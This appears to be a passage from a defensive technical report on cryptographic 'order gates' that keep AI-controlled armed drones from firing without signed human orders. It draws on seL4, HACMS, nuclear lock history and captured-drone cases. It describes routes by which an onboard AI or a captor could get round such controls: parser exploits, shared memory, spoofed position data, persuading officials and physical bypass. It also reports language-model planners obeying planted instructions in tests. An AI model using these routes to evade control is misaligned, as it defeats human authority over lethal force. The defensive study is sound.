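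To make the gate tamper-proof, the designer must keep the AI from changing the gate's program, verification key or counter. But the AI still has to send the gate requests, and a malformed request might trigger an error in the code that parses it. According to *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025), from the US military's research agency DARPA, roughly 80% of the software vulnerabilities in a widely used public catalog involve parsing. A gate that accepts only a few message types of fixed length gives an attacker fewer ways to exploit such errors. The AI might also tamper with the gate through memory, which the accelerator chips that run AI models often read and write directly. If the gate shares that memory, separate hardware has to block the accelerator from the gate's part.

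The size requirement rules out a second AI as the gate, because nobody can completely analyze a model with billions of parameters. Such a model might still be useful as an extra warning system. The core of *AuthGuard-R* is about 1,800 lines of Python, which is short enough to review, but the program also relies on Python itself and a cryptography library, which are much larger. A gate for a weapon would need to rely on less underlying code.

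### What isolation achieves

Suppose the gate on Drone 0417 meets all three requirements, and the AI tries to drop the bomb without an order. It can keep sending the gate any bytes it chooses, but the bomb stays locked unless they include a valid signature. The AI can read the verification key, so it can test guesses on its own computer. If the best attack takes 2¹²⁸ attempts, a computer making a trillion attempts a second for 30 years has about a 3 in a billion billion chance of success. A more intelligent AI's guesses are no more likely to be right.

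Chepuri and Srivastava prove a related result: whatever the AI proposes, it cannot enlarge the set of actions that the signed mission permits.

These arguments assume that the signature scheme has no shortcut for forging signatures, and a more intelligent AI might find one. A drone's computer could not run models as large as those behind the December 2026 findings, but its AI could use a method that a larger model had found. Hybrid signatures reduce this risk.

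The AI must also have no access to the signing keys. Isolating the gate on the drone achieves little if the officials' signing equipment runs the same AI or accepts commands from the drone. The gate's program must be correct, and the hardware must have no connection that the designers overlooked. In 2026 several companies' AI models entered real outside systems during tests, so an owner should trace and test every connection instead of relying on the wiring diagram.

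The simplest arrangement to inspect is a gate on its own chip, with one narrow data line to the AI's computer. Some civilian systems also use separate hardware. Blycha and colleagues mention an NVIDIA platform, launched in September 2026, that can use it to quarantine an AI agent that tries to leave its sandbox. Putting the gate and the AI on one processor saves weight and money, but isolation then depends on the operating system.

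### Evidence from seL4 and HACMS

The best-studied software for this purpose is seL4, a microkernel (an operating system core reduced to its basic functions) with about 10,000 lines of C. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes computer-checked proofs that this code does what its specification requires. Further proofs show that a program running on seL4 can never gain more access than the system's access policy allows or change data that the policy protects from it. With the right policy, an AI in one partition cannot alter a verification key or counter in another.

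The proofs also cover attempts to read another program's data, but not timing channels, in which one program learns about another from small delays. This gap matters less for an order gate than for most secure systems, because the gate's verification key is public and the gate holds little secret data.

Configuration is a bigger concern. A system like the one on a test drone contains tens of thousands of internal objects and permissions, and one mistake could connect two partitions that should be separate. The seL4 researchers therefore built tools that generate the configuration along with a proof that it matches the intended design. Their proof for the program that sets up the partitions at startup covers a detailed model of the program, but not yet its code.

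DARPA tested this approach on aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program. In 2013 its red team, a group of professional hackers, attacked Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter and gained enough control to crash it or send it anywhere they chose. Boeing engineers then divided the software on its mission computer into partitions running on seL4. One component authenticated commands from the ground station and provided the only route to the flight computer. The camera software, which the team expected to have flaws, ran in a separate partition. An order gate could use almost the same layout, with the AI in place of the camera software.

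According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the red team had six weeks to break in and failed. DARPA next gave the team control of the camera partition, but even with all the code and documentation, they could not break out of it. In February 2017 the researchers repeated the test in flight near Mesa, Arizona, with test pilots on board, and the helicopter flew its course normally.

Fisher reports in *Formal Methods at Scale* that HACMS researchers also proved that the vehicle would act on the authenticated messages it received. A weapon needs this property as well, because a compromised AI that can't forge orders might still block genuine ones.

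DARPA says the design mathematically guaranteed that the hackers would stay in the camera partition. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* is more cautious, noting that the argument connecting the proofs to the security of the whole aircraft was informal and that the networking component was ordinary C code. The failed attacks are also limited evidence because, as Anderson had pointed out, a system's security remains unknown when testers fail to break into it. The HACMS hackers worked without today's AI tools, and a speaker at the seL4 Summit (2026) said that AI analysis began to uncover critical software vulnerabilities early that year. A proof is stronger evidence than failed attacks because it holds however skilled the attacker is, as long as its assumptions are true.

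Several military projects have followed. DARPA says it has applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025) describes a 2024 test on the MRZR, a light military off-road vehicle, in which the red team hacked into the system but could not make the vehicle do anything its operator had not approved. DARPA's *Accelerating Cyber Resilience* reports that the Air Force chose the MQ-9, a large armed drone, for its own trial of the agency's tools.

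The project closest to a small autonomous weapon involves a tube-launched air vehicle. Collins Aerospace (2024) says the vehicle's mission computer supports the autonomous delivery of "kinetic or non-kinetic effects", and Collins Aerospace (2025) reports that its team has completed an initial integration of seL4. Engineers are also adapting seL4 to the Throwbot 3, a small reconnaissance robot that soldiers and police throw into buildings. One reason is that an enemy could carry the robot off and take it apart.

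### What isolation leaves open

Another speaker at the seL4 Summit warned that a system can still behave badly when every component works as proven. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a kind of attack that threatens both the HACMS approach and live monitoring of a drone's behavior when either is used alone. In HACMS, the worst the hackers could do from the camera partition was send false data to the mission software, which checked it. Mills and colleagues strongly favor formal methods but warn that adversaries can corrupt the data military AI relies on.

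The most direct problem for an order gate is false position data, which would let the AI use the bridge order somewhere else. The gate can catch sudden jumps: a drone flying at 50 meters per second covers 500 meters in ten seconds, so a reported move of 5 kilometers in that time is false. But this test would miss a false position that drifts by 2 meters per second, which is wrong by more than 7 kilometers after an hour. Wiring a satellite receiver directly to the gate keeps the AI from altering the receiver's reports, but the satellite signal itself could be false. Detecting that takes a sensor that does not use satellites, and cheap motion sensors lose accuracy within minutes.

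The gate should test where the bomb will land as well as where the drone is. Without air resistance, a bomb released at 50 meters per second from an altitude of 1,000 meters lands about 700 meters ahead of the release point. If the gate checked only that the drone was within 300 meters of the bridge, it could approve a release that put the bomb well outside the permitted area.

Even with accurate data, the AI may apply a valid order to the wrong object. An order to strike a bridge might permit strikes anywhere within a circle with a radius of 300 meters, which covers 28 hectares and may also contain houses. The gate can check the location but not whether the target is a bridge, because software that could recognize one would be too complex to analyze completely. Reducing the radius to 30 meters reduces this risk by cutting the permitted area by 99%, but the gate will then refuse some legitimate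 strikes when its position estimate is slightly off.

Narrow orders work less well against moving targets, because a location does not identify a ship or a truck. The owner could require people to confirm the target before weapon release, using images from a camera whose output the AI cannot alter. If jamming cuts the link, the owner has to rely on the AI to recognize the target or give up the attack.

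Isolation also does not prevent ramming or other harms that no gate controls, although the owner can leave off equipment the mission does not need.

An AI that cannot sign orders may still persuade officials to sign them, especially officials who see only its video and its description of the target. Suppose each official has a 10% chance of believing a false report. The chance that at least three out of five believe it is about 0.9% if they judge independently, but could be close to 10% if they all rely on the same video. So the officials need some information that did not pass through the platform's AI, and they should read the order's actual fields before they sign. *AuthGuard-R* displays those fields to the operator and is meant to highlight permissions that create physical or privacy risks.

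### How AuthGuard-R performed

*AuthGuard-R* treats the AI only as a source of proposals. Its software converts each proposal into a standard form that lists the action, object, place and any numerical values. If a field is missing or ambiguous, the software rejects the proposal instead of filling the field in by inference. It also records where each value came from, so text the robot's camera reads on a sign cannot change the destination in the signed mission.

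Each proposal then goes to two separate gates, and the robot acts only if both accept. The authorization gate checks whether the signed mission permits the action, and the safety gate checks whether the action is physically safe. Because a robot that rejects everything may get stuck somewhere dangerous, the design allows a few emergency actions, such as stopping, under a separate policy.

Chepuri and Srivastava first tried 11 unauthorized actions and 7 legitimate ones, all physically safe. The safety gate alone accepted all 18 because they had deliberately chosen actions it would accept. The two gates together rejected the 11 unauthorized actions and accepted the 7 legitimate ones. Seven is too few to measure how often the gates wrongly refuse legitimate actions, since a system that refused a third of them would still have about a 6% chance of accepting all seven.

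In half of the 240 trials with language models, the planted instructions were fixed. In the other half, a second model revised them based on the planner's response.

| Planner | Planted instructions | Trials in which the planner followed them | Resulting actions the gate rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Revised | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
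| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Revised | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |

Cases where a model refused the planted instructions by itself did not count as successes for the gate. Changing the model greatly affected how often the planner misbehaved, but not whether the gate stopped it.

In 17 of its 23 failures, Claude accepted a substitute for the approved object. The gate caught these easily just by comparing names, because every object in the data had one. A bridge seen through a drone's camera has no such label, so this kind of error would be much harder for a weapon's gate to catch.

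The gate let one mistake through in an early trial. The robot was supposed to return to base only when its battery was low, but the signed mission left out that condition, so the gate accepted an unnecessary return. It rejected the same action once the researchers added the condition. Similarly, a gate on a weapon would not enforce a limit that officials left out of a strike order.

Uchibeke reports a larger test of a similar check on software agents, with a $5,000 bounty for attackers. Under a permissive policy, attackers succeeded in manipulating the model 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded. Uchibeke works for the company behind the check and says the check does not protect against permitted actions that have unintended effects.

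### Replacing the AI

Secure boot makes it harder for an attacker to load a different AI onto the drone. The computer starts from code in memory that cannot be changed. That code verifies the signature on the next program before running it, and each program then verifies the one after it. The owner can extend this chain to the AI's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, by signing a hash of the file that contains them. At 500 megabytes per second, hashing an 8-gigabyte file takes 16 seconds. The computer also needs a record of the lowest version it may accept, or an attacker could load an older approved model with a known flaw.

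Attestation lets another device check which programs the computer has loaded. A protected chip records hashes of the programs and signs them in reply to a fresh challenge. Headquarters, or the gate itself, can compare the hashes with an approved list before a mission.

Both methods identify the software that started, but neither shows that the software will behave well. In the *AuthGuard-R* tests, unaltered models followed planted instructions, and an approved model may also have picked up unwanted aims in training. Someone with physical access may be able to make the chip skip a secure boot check.

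The gate should apply every test in full, even when the approved AI is present. If it relaxed a test for that AI, anyone who could sign a model file, fake an attestation or mislead the approved model could weaken the control on firing. A gate that doesn't rely on any AI gives the same protection after every replacement, so the owner can update the AI often without approving the gate again.

The owner could still require attestation as well, and keep the weapon locked if the AI is not on the approved list. This would stop an attacker's model from using a genuine order against the wrong target. It would also cause more wrong refusals, for example when technicians install a new model in a hurry and forget to update the list. Secure boot and signed weights are most valuable for what the gate does not control, such as how the drone flies and which object it selects inside the approved area.

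## Why capture lets an attacker remove the check but not forge orders

An onboard AI can only send messages to the gate, but an enemy who recovers Drone 0417 from a field, or a technician in the owner's depot, can open the drone up. If one of them reads out every byte it stores, he gets the verification key, the gate's program, the counter and the record of past orders. None of this lets him sign an order for Drone 0418, or even a new order for Drone 0417, but he can still try to make Drone 0417 work without a signed order.

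### Shared, separate and public keys

How much a captor gains from one drone depends on the kind of key inside it. Suppose the owner has 10,000 drones and authenticates orders with secret keys instead of signatures. Headquarters computes a short code, typically 16 bytes, from the order and the secret key. The drone repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and compares the results. If all 10,000 drones hold the same secret key, a captor who extracts it from one can command them all. If each drone has a different key, he can command only the one he captured. If the drones instead check signatures with a public key, extracting that key doesn't let him forge orders to any of them.

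| Key stored on each drone | Drones he can command after one extraction | After 20 extractions | Bytes needed to authenticate one order to all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret for the whole fleet | 10,000 | 10,000 | 16 |
| One secret per batch of 100 | 100 | Up to 2,000 | 1,600 |
| One secret per drone | 1 | 20 | 160,000 |
| One public key (ML-DSA-87) | 0 | 0 | 4,627 |

Separate secrets have advantages. At 2,400 bits per second, a code for one drone takes a twentieth of a second to send, compared with 15 seconds for an ML-DSA-87 signature, and quantum computers pose little threat to such codes. But each drone needs its own code, so an order to the whole fleet would take about nine minutes. The bigger problem is that headquarters needs every drone's secret to compute the codes, so anyone who steals these secrets can command the fleet. A factory that loads secrets into drones could also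 keep copies, whereas one that loads a public key learns nothing that helps it forge orders.

Designers of nuclear weapons faced the same choice. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook, describes an early US plan for a secret code that released a lock deep inside the weapon. Technicians who exposed the lock to replace its power supply might learn the code, so the designers could not use one code for every weapon. One option was to give each small batch of warheads its own code. A single message from the president then had to work for many different codes, without letting a technician who learned one of them work out the master code. The chapter says US systems now use public-key cryptography for this one-way step.

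The zeros in the table cover only stolen keys. A captor can also search the gate's program for a parsing error, and a malformed message that exploits one could work against the whole fleet until the owner fixed the error.

### What else the drone holds

A drone also needs keys for jobs other than checking orders, and many of these have to be secret.

| Item on board | What a captor could do with it | What else is at risk |
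|---|---|---|
| Radio link key | Watch the video feed or send flight commands | Every platform that uses the same key |
| Identification key, for answering friend-or-foe queries | Make an enemy aircraft appear friendly | Forces that trust the key, until it changes |
| Military satellite navigation key | Use the encrypted signal, and perhaps imitate it | Receivers that use the same key |
| Device identity key | Impersonate this drone to headquarters | Decisions based on its reports |
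| Signed order not yet used | Carry out the strike, within the order's area and time window | Any other drone the order names |

If all 10,000 drones share the same radio key, a captor could use it to steer other drones into the ground or into a crowd, though the gate would still prevent him from arming their bombs. Owners can limit the damage by using separate keys that expire after each mission, as in the Weinstein patent.

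### Three kinds of bypass

Whoever holds the drone can replace the verification key with his own. The drone otherwise works as designed, but it obeys his orders and rejects the owner's. Permanent memory prevents him from overwriting the key, but he can swap the chip that contains it.

The captor can also replace the whole gate with a part that approves everything. The designer can make this harder by making the fuze require a reply that only the original gate can compute. The captor must then extract the secret used to compute that reply or replace the fuze as well.

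Finally, he can bypass the gate and drive the firing circuit directly. The gate is a switch on the path to the detonator, and someone with the weapon on a bench can supply energy beyond it. Stronger signatures do not prevent any of these attacks, because the attacker never has to present a signature. However, each attack gives him control of only the drone he has worked on.

### How nuclear locks resisted bypass

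Designers of permissive action links (PALs) also had to worry about bypass. Around 1960 the United States kept many nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe. At one base, inspectors found a nuclear-armed aircraft ready to take off with a foreign pilot, guarded by an 18-year-old American with a rifle. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew, one of the inspectors, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

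In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for the weapons in Europe. Historians disagree about whom the order was meant to stop. Computer scientist Steven Bellovin argues in *When your security is too secure* (2025) that the concern was host countries and Warsaw Pact troops who might overrun the bases. *Nuclear Command and Control* says that Kennedy's science adviser listed unauthorized use by American officers first.

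The US military strongly opposed permissive action links (PALs), the locks on nuclear weapons, partly because it feared they would make the weapons less reliable. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) says the generals accepted the locks because they could move locked weapons closer to the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. Feaver (2017) says weapons in remote places near potential battlefields had PALs later in the Cold War. Navy weapons at sea did not have them, because they were less likely to be captured and submarines were hard to reach by radio.

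Bellovin's earlier *Permissive Action Links* (1999) collects published accounts of the locks. The first were three-digit mechanical combination locks. Later ones had four digits, so that two people could each know half the code. Electrical versions went from four digits to six and then twelve. At one guess per second, someone could try every four-digit code in under three hours and every six-digit code in 12 days. Later PALs therefore disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. Someone allowed five guesses at a six-digit code would have a 1 in 200,000 chance of unlocking the weapon.

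Bypassing a PAL was harder to prevent than guessing its code. Engineers had attached the first PALs to the weapon's circuits and realized that someone could wire around them fairly easily. So they moved the locks deep inside the weapon and marked some of them misleadingly to keep an intruder without the manual from recognizing them.

In 1961 scientists at Livermore, a US weapons laboratory, began trying to build a weapon that would become unusable if anyone interfered with its lock, rather than an indestructible lock. By 1964 they had shown that this could work. Later designs put a protective skin around the PAL or the entire weapon, and piercing the skin damages the weapon so badly that it has to go back to the factory.

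Putting a lock deep inside a weapon takes space. *Nuclear Command and Control* reports that atomic demolition munitions, which soldiers carried to their targets, were too small and simple to make a PAL inaccessible, so the army also stored them in containers that sensed tampering. Many drone warheads would have the same problem. PALs were also expensive. According to *Permissive Action Links*, one of the later six-digit types cost $50,000 in 1984.

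### How far to trust the assurances

The boldest claim about PALs comes from a 1987 book by Stein and Feaver, which Bellovin quotes. They reported a belief at the time that, with the later types, even someone who had the weapon, its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate it without the code.

Admiral Gerald Miller had been more cautious when he told Congress in 1976 that a sophisticated enemy might defeat the protective devices over time. He said this was why the military also had ways to destroy weapons it was about to lose. His remarks covered nuclear weapons in general, so they do not directly contradict a claim about the newest locks. Anderson and Kuhn, in *Tamper Resistance*, conclude from attacks on smartcards and other security chips that relying on tamper resistance is problematic, but they did not test a PAL.

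Nobody outside the nuclear establishment can check the claim, because the designs are secret. Competing government agencies try to break into the devices, according to *Nuclear Command and Control*, and the weapons are also protected by armed guards, surprise inspections and a rule that nobody may approach one alone. The planners assumed that a renegade government would sacrifice several stolen bombs, and some of its technicians, to get one that worked. The claim therefore applies to a lock that is seldom the weapon's only protection, on a weapon whose owner spends enormous sums to protect it.

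Bellovin labels his account of how modern PALs work as guesswork. His 2004 slides offer two hypothetical designs. In one, the PAL controls switches on the electrical path to the detonators, and a protective skin prevents bypass. In the other, the weapon contains encrypted timing data or program code that it cannot use without a key from outside. He found several hints of the first design but no published evidence of encrypted timing. A 1961 memo by Agnew supports the first design for early PALs. It describes a prototype in which a decoder in a hard-to-reach part of the weapon would interrupt the arming circuits until it received the right code.

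Bellovin also found no sign of public-key cryptography in PALs themselves, apart from a prototype built in the late 1980s that never entered service. This need not conflict with the textbook chapter, which is more recent and may refer to the wider system for distributing codes.

### Making the order part of the weapon

A signature check returns a yes or no, and a captor can replace the result with a yes. In a stronger design, the order carries a key that decrypts something the weapon needs. *Permissive Action Links* credits a version of this design to the engineer Phil Karn, who suggested encrypting all of a nuclear weapon's program and data except a small startup program, and putting the decryption key in the release message.

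For Drone 0417, the owner would choose a random key *K* before delivery, encrypt some essential data *D* with it, and leave only the encrypted copy on board. The five officials would hold shares of *K*. When three of them approved a strike, they would recover *K* and include it in the signed order. The gate would check the signature and the other fields as before, then decrypt *D*. A captor who removed the gate would still lack *D*, and could not guess *K* if it were 128 bits long.

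Each drone needs a different *K*, or one recorded order could unlock the whole fleet. The officials must also encrypt *K* for transmission, because otherwise an enemy could record it and use it after capturing the drone. With BLS signatures, they would not need to store 10,000 split keys. Any three officials who sign the words "Unlock Drone 0417" produce the same signature, so the owner can use a hash of it as *K*. Three officials would sign once at the factory to create *K* and again to release it. FROST signatures cannot serve this purpose because they contain fresh random numbers. BLS does not resist quantum attack.

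Decryption does not replace the gate's other checks. The owner fixes *K* before anyone knows the target, so *K* cannot restrict the weapon to one bridge or a two-hour window. Once the drone has decrypted *D*, anyone who captures the drone may have a working weapon. If officials cancel the strike, the drone must erase *D*, and the owner should encrypt a fresh copy under a new key. Losing *K* would also make a sound weapon useless, at least until the owner reloaded it.

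The design's strength is limited by how hard it is for a captor to rebuild *D*. The owner also can't withhold anything the drone needs before an order arrives, which rules out most of its flight software. The following are rough judgments about what else might be withheld.

| Withheld data | What a captor could use instead | Cost to the captor |
|---|---|---|
| Software for the final attack | His own program on an open-source autopilot | Weeks of work, but only once for each type of drone |
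| AI weights for recognizing targets | Another model or a human pilot | Some accuracy |
| Corrections for this drone's own sensors | New measurements on a test bench | Perhaps hours for every drone |
| Fuze program and settings | A different fuze | A spare fuze and the time to fit it |
| Firing data for a nuclear weapon | Calculations and tests that few states can perform | Possibly the entire nuclear explosion |

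Designers can withhold the most from a nuclear weapon because it needs precise timing to work. If the firing sequence is wrong, the conventional explosive may go off and scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. But Bellovin doubts that encrypted timing is practical for every design, because some designs have few timings that can be varied.

A conventional charge needs no such information, because any suitable detonator can release the energy in its explosive. A captor can also remove the charge and put it in a weapon of his own. Encryption could deny him a guided weapon that finds targets by itself, but he would still have the explosive and probably most of the aircraft.

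The sensor corrections are most useful against an attacker who holds many drones. An enemy with one drone can measure them again in a few hours, but a faction with 10,000 has to repeat the work for each one, because the corrections for one drone do not fit another.

### One weapon or thousands

A PAL has failed if a thief gets one bomb to work, even if he ruins nine others. A gate on a conventionally armed drone can fail far more often and still be useful. If an enemy spends three months bypassing the gate on Drone 0417, he gains one armed drone, which he could often have built or bought for less. The secrets and technology inside are probably worth more to him than the drone's use as a weapon.

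A mutinous part of the owner's own forces has a different problem. It has the drones, but needs hundreds or thousands of them to work soon. It has to develop a bypass only once, but must carry it out on every drone. If *N* is the number of drones, *h* the hours of work on each, *w* the number of technicians and *d* the hours they work per day, the conversion takes

*N* × *h* / (*w* × *d*) days.

Suppose the faction has 40 technicians who each work ten hours a day, or 400 hours a day in total. The table uses made-up times for four kinds of bypass.

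| Work on each drone | 500 drones | 10,000 drones |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes: load a new verification key by cable | 25 minutes | Less than a day |
| 30 minutes: swap a plug-in gate | Less than a day | 12.5 days |
| 8 hours: open a sealed module and replace parts | 10 days | 200 days |
| 40 hours: rebuild the fuze and measure the sensors again | 50 days | 1,000 days |

The first row shows why the rules for replacing keys matter. If a depot's ordinary maintenance equipment can install a new verification key, the faction can take over the whole fleet in a day. But if the gate accepts a new key only with the approval of the officials who hold the old one, the technicians have to open the hardware instead.

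Spare parts can limit the faction more than labor does. Suppose the eight-hour method needs a new module for each drone, and the depot has 300. The faction then has to stop at 300 drones, however many technicians it recruits, unless it also controls a factory. Mistakes also slow the work. If one attempt in five ruins the drone, producing 500 working drones takes 625 attempts and 12.5 days instead of ten.

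Whether this delay is enough depends on the conflict. Eight hours per drone could prevent a faction from using most of the fleet in a coup that ends within a week. But the faction would still gain about 50 drones a day, enough to attack a parliament or a headquarters. In a civil war lasting a year, it could convert all 10,000. The delay shrinks in proportion to the number of technicians, so 400 technicians could convert the fleet in 20 days instead of 200.

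The faction could also start converting drones in secret before it rebels. If it had converted 500 of the 10,000, inspectors who opened 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided that they could recognize a converted gate and did not answer to the faction. Inspectors can read out the verification key and compare it with the correct one without handling any secret, but they also have to examine the hardware, because a replacement gate could report the correct key while using another.

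After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had a nuclear arsenal on its territory, skilled technicians and time. According to Budjeryn (2022), Russia's president and the commander of the former Soviet republics' joint forces kept launch authority, and the control cables led to Moscow. TIME reported that senior Russian officers expected Ukraine to need six months to a year to break the codes on its 1,650 warheads. Ukraine later gave the weapons up, so nobody learned whether the estimate was right. Russia wanted them back, which gave its officers a reason to make the danger look urgent. TIME's report also does not separate the time needed to find a method from the time needed for each warhead, a difference that could amount to years for a large arsenal.

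A force can also undermine its own locks without opening any weapons. Former launch officer Bruce Blair said that the US Air Force kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code to enable a missile, but Bellovin accepts Blair's account. The codes were meant to restrain launch crews, who already had to turn two keys several meters apart almost simultaneously. From what Bellovin has read, every launch officer worked out how to turn both keys alone with a spoon and some string.

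Keeping enough key shares for a valid signature in every squadron's safe would be the signed-order equivalent of setting a launch code to eight zeros. The drones would hold the correct verification key and an intact gate, so inspectors who examined only the drones would find nothing wrong.

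## What has happened to captured drones and vessels

Several armed forces have recovered an opponent's drones in good enough condition to take apart. No public account mentions an order gate on any of these machines, so the cases cannot show how long a gate would resist tampering. They do give some idea of a platform's condition when captured, what the captor learns from it and how long the analysis takes.

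### The RQ-170 in Iran

The RQ-170 Sentinel is a stealth reconnaissance drone that the CIA flew over Iran from Afghanistan. US operators lost contact with one on November 29, 2011, according to Iran Times, and Iran announced its capture on December 4. Iranian television showed the aircraft nearly whole, with a dent in the left wing and banners hiding its underside. President Obama asked for it back, and Iran refused.

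The US and Iranian governments disagree about how the drone came down. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an unnamed engineer says that Iranian specialists jammed the control link, which put the drone on autopilot, and then fed it false GPS signals until it landed in Iran as if at its home base. He says they did not need to crack the control signals. He attributes the damage to the drone's underside to a small difference in altitude between the landing site and the home base. Western specialists told the newspaper that such an attack was plausible.

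A senior US official told Fox News the story was "ludicrous". A congressional official who knew of the CIA's ten-week review blamed a US technical fault, and a former intelligence official said one of the drone's three main data streams had started sending bad information. But the reviewers could not reproduce the fault.

Iran Times suggests that the drone may have lain undiscovered for up to five days. That would be strange if Iranian specialists had chosen the landing site, but Iran may have delayed its announcement. Iran Times' *US says that's baloney* adds that the landing site and the drone's base were at very different latitudes, but this may be a mix-up, because the engineer compared their altitudes, not their latitudes. Spoofing is possible, but the detailed public case for it comes from one anonymous engineer.

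Iran's claims about the data are also hard to check. According to NDTV, state television was reporting by mid-December 2011 that experts were in the final stages of recovering it. On April 22, 2012, General Amir Ali Hajizadeh of Iran's Revolutionary Guards said Iran had decoded all of it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran's cyber prowess* lists the details he gave as proof: work on the drone in California in October 2010, a flight from Kandahar that November, a return to Los Angeles in December, and a flight over Osama bin Laden's hideout two weeks before the raid that killed him. According to The Journal, he also said Iran had recovered some erased data.

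If the details are right, Iran probably read something stored on the aircraft, but they do not show that it broke any encryption. American sources told Iran Times that maintenance and flight records would not be encrypted, because ground crews who lack the codes have to use them. The Washington Post had reported in May 2011 that stealth drones had watched bin Laden's compound, so Hajizadeh could have taken that detail from the newspaper. In February 2013 Iranian television broadcast aerial video that it said came from the drone, but even genuine video would not show whether the stored file had been encrypted.

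The evidence that Iran copied the drone is better. C4ISRNET's *Israel Air Force says seized Iranian drone is a knockoff* includes a photograph, dated May 11, 2014, of Iran's supreme leader with the captured aircraft and a locally made copy. Air Recognition's *Iranian drone shot down a copy of the CIA's RQ-170 Sentinel* dates the first test to 2014 and the unveiling of a derivative, the Saeqeh, to 2016. In February 2018 an Israeli helicopter shot down a drone of this family. "They more or less duplicated it," said an Israeli general quoted in Sputnik's *Alleged Iranian UAV captured by Israel is 'copy' of US' Sentinel UAV* (2018).

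The experts in The Day's *The drone shot down by Israel was an Iranian copy* based their judgment on the drone's shape, as seen in video and pictures of the wreckage, and shape is the easiest thing to copy. UAS Vision reports that the Iranian version is smaller and carries four bombs on the outside, which would spoil its stealth, and that many people doubted Iran could reproduce the radar-absorbing coating. None of these accounts shows that Iran copied the Sentinel's electronics or software.

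### A glider, a strike drone and a submarine

In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship took a US underwater glider from the sea off the Philippines while the American survey ship that operated it waited nearby to collect it. Gliders are slow drones that measure conditions such as water temperature and salinity, and the Pentagon said this one was a commercial model gathering unclassified data. China returned it after five days and did not publish any findings.

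Five days is long enough to copy an unprotected memory and photograph every circuit board. If the glider had been a weapon with an order gate, the captor could also have swapped the verification key or added a chip before returning the glider. An owner who recovers such a weapon should replace the gate, because an inspection might miss the tampering.

On October 5, 2024, a Russian fighter shot down one of Russia's own S-70 Okhotniks, a large stealthy strike drone, over Ukrainian-held territory, apparently because its operators had lost control of it and did not want Ukraine to have it. Russia made no official comment at the time. The wreck burned, but Ukrainian teams collected large pieces of the aircraft and the remains of a glide bomb. About a month later, Ukrainian military intelligence published a list of Western-made chips from the wreck, but no data from their memories. The missile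 hit did not keep the electronics out of Ukrainian hands, though it may have destroyed the data stored on them.

The latest major loss is a Dive-LD, a 19-foot uncrewed submarine made by the US company Anduril. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said on September 8, 2026 that they had captured it at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz (Ali and Brock, 2026, *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*). *Underwater Drone Captured By Iran Matches American Anduril Model* (Sutton, 2026) identifies it as a Dive-LD from details such as flood holes, fastenings and a small transparent mast. *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy's Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the vessel as largely intact.

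The United States acknowledged losing the vessel but not that it was captured by force. A military spokesman told DefenseScoop (*U.S. military’s Anduril Dive-LD drone was ‘dead in the water’*) that the vessel had malfunctioned more than a day earlier. He said it was an older model, had collected no sensitive data and carried no classified sonar or radar. Anduril's founder said the vessel had worked in the region for months and that its designers had expected some captures (Binnie, *Anduril confirms Iran captured UUV*). These statements are compatible, but both speakers had reason to play down the loss. A vessel with no classified sensors may still hold radio keys, mission plans and navigation software.

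Two weeks after the capture, a Revolutionary Guards spokesman said that reverse engineering would begin, according to Press TV's *Iran to begin reverse-engineering captured US underwater drone* (2026). In Reuters' *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone* (2026), Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, says Iranian engineers could definitely copy the mechanical systems but that the software has built-in defenses. The article does not describe those defenses, so outsiders cannot judge how long they might last.

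A captor may also get help examining what it captures. Sutton says Iran may share the Dive-LD with Russia or China. After the RQ-170's capture, an adviser to Iran's defense minister said those two countries were the most insistent in asking about it, though Russia had denied approaching Iran. The designer of a gate should therefore assume that the best-equipped laboratory among the captor's partners will examine it.

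### Teardowns in Ukraine

Ukraine has had far more material to study. Russia began launching the Iranian Shahed-136 attack drone in September 2022 under the name Geran-2, then built it at home and added new types. Ukrainian investigators have taken many of these drones apart, and much of what they publish lists the foreign chips inside, partly to help enforce sanctions. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) mentions American and European parts in the jet-powered Geran-5. It also lists three other Russian weapons with the Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that can run AI models: the V2U attack drone, the Shahed variant MS001 and the S-71M cruise missile.

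The chip in a captured drone shows little about what its software did. In 2025 a Ukrainian general said the MS001 drone identifies targets on its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, but a parts list could not confirm this. Investigators learned more from a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone that exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, and killed three civilians. It had a camera and a Jetson Orin but no radio antenna for an operator.

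The drone's Jetson computer was not encrypted. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts viewed the terrain images the drone used to navigate and examined code that showed what kinds of targets it would attack. Some similar drones had failed to detonate and stayed largely intact. DroneXL says the drone had most likely learned to recognize propane tanks.

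The investigators read this computer without having to defeat any encryption. A captor who could also change the stored files would be a greater danger to a gate on the same computer. The published accounts do not show whether the investigators could have changed the files, because a computer without encryption may still have secure boot.

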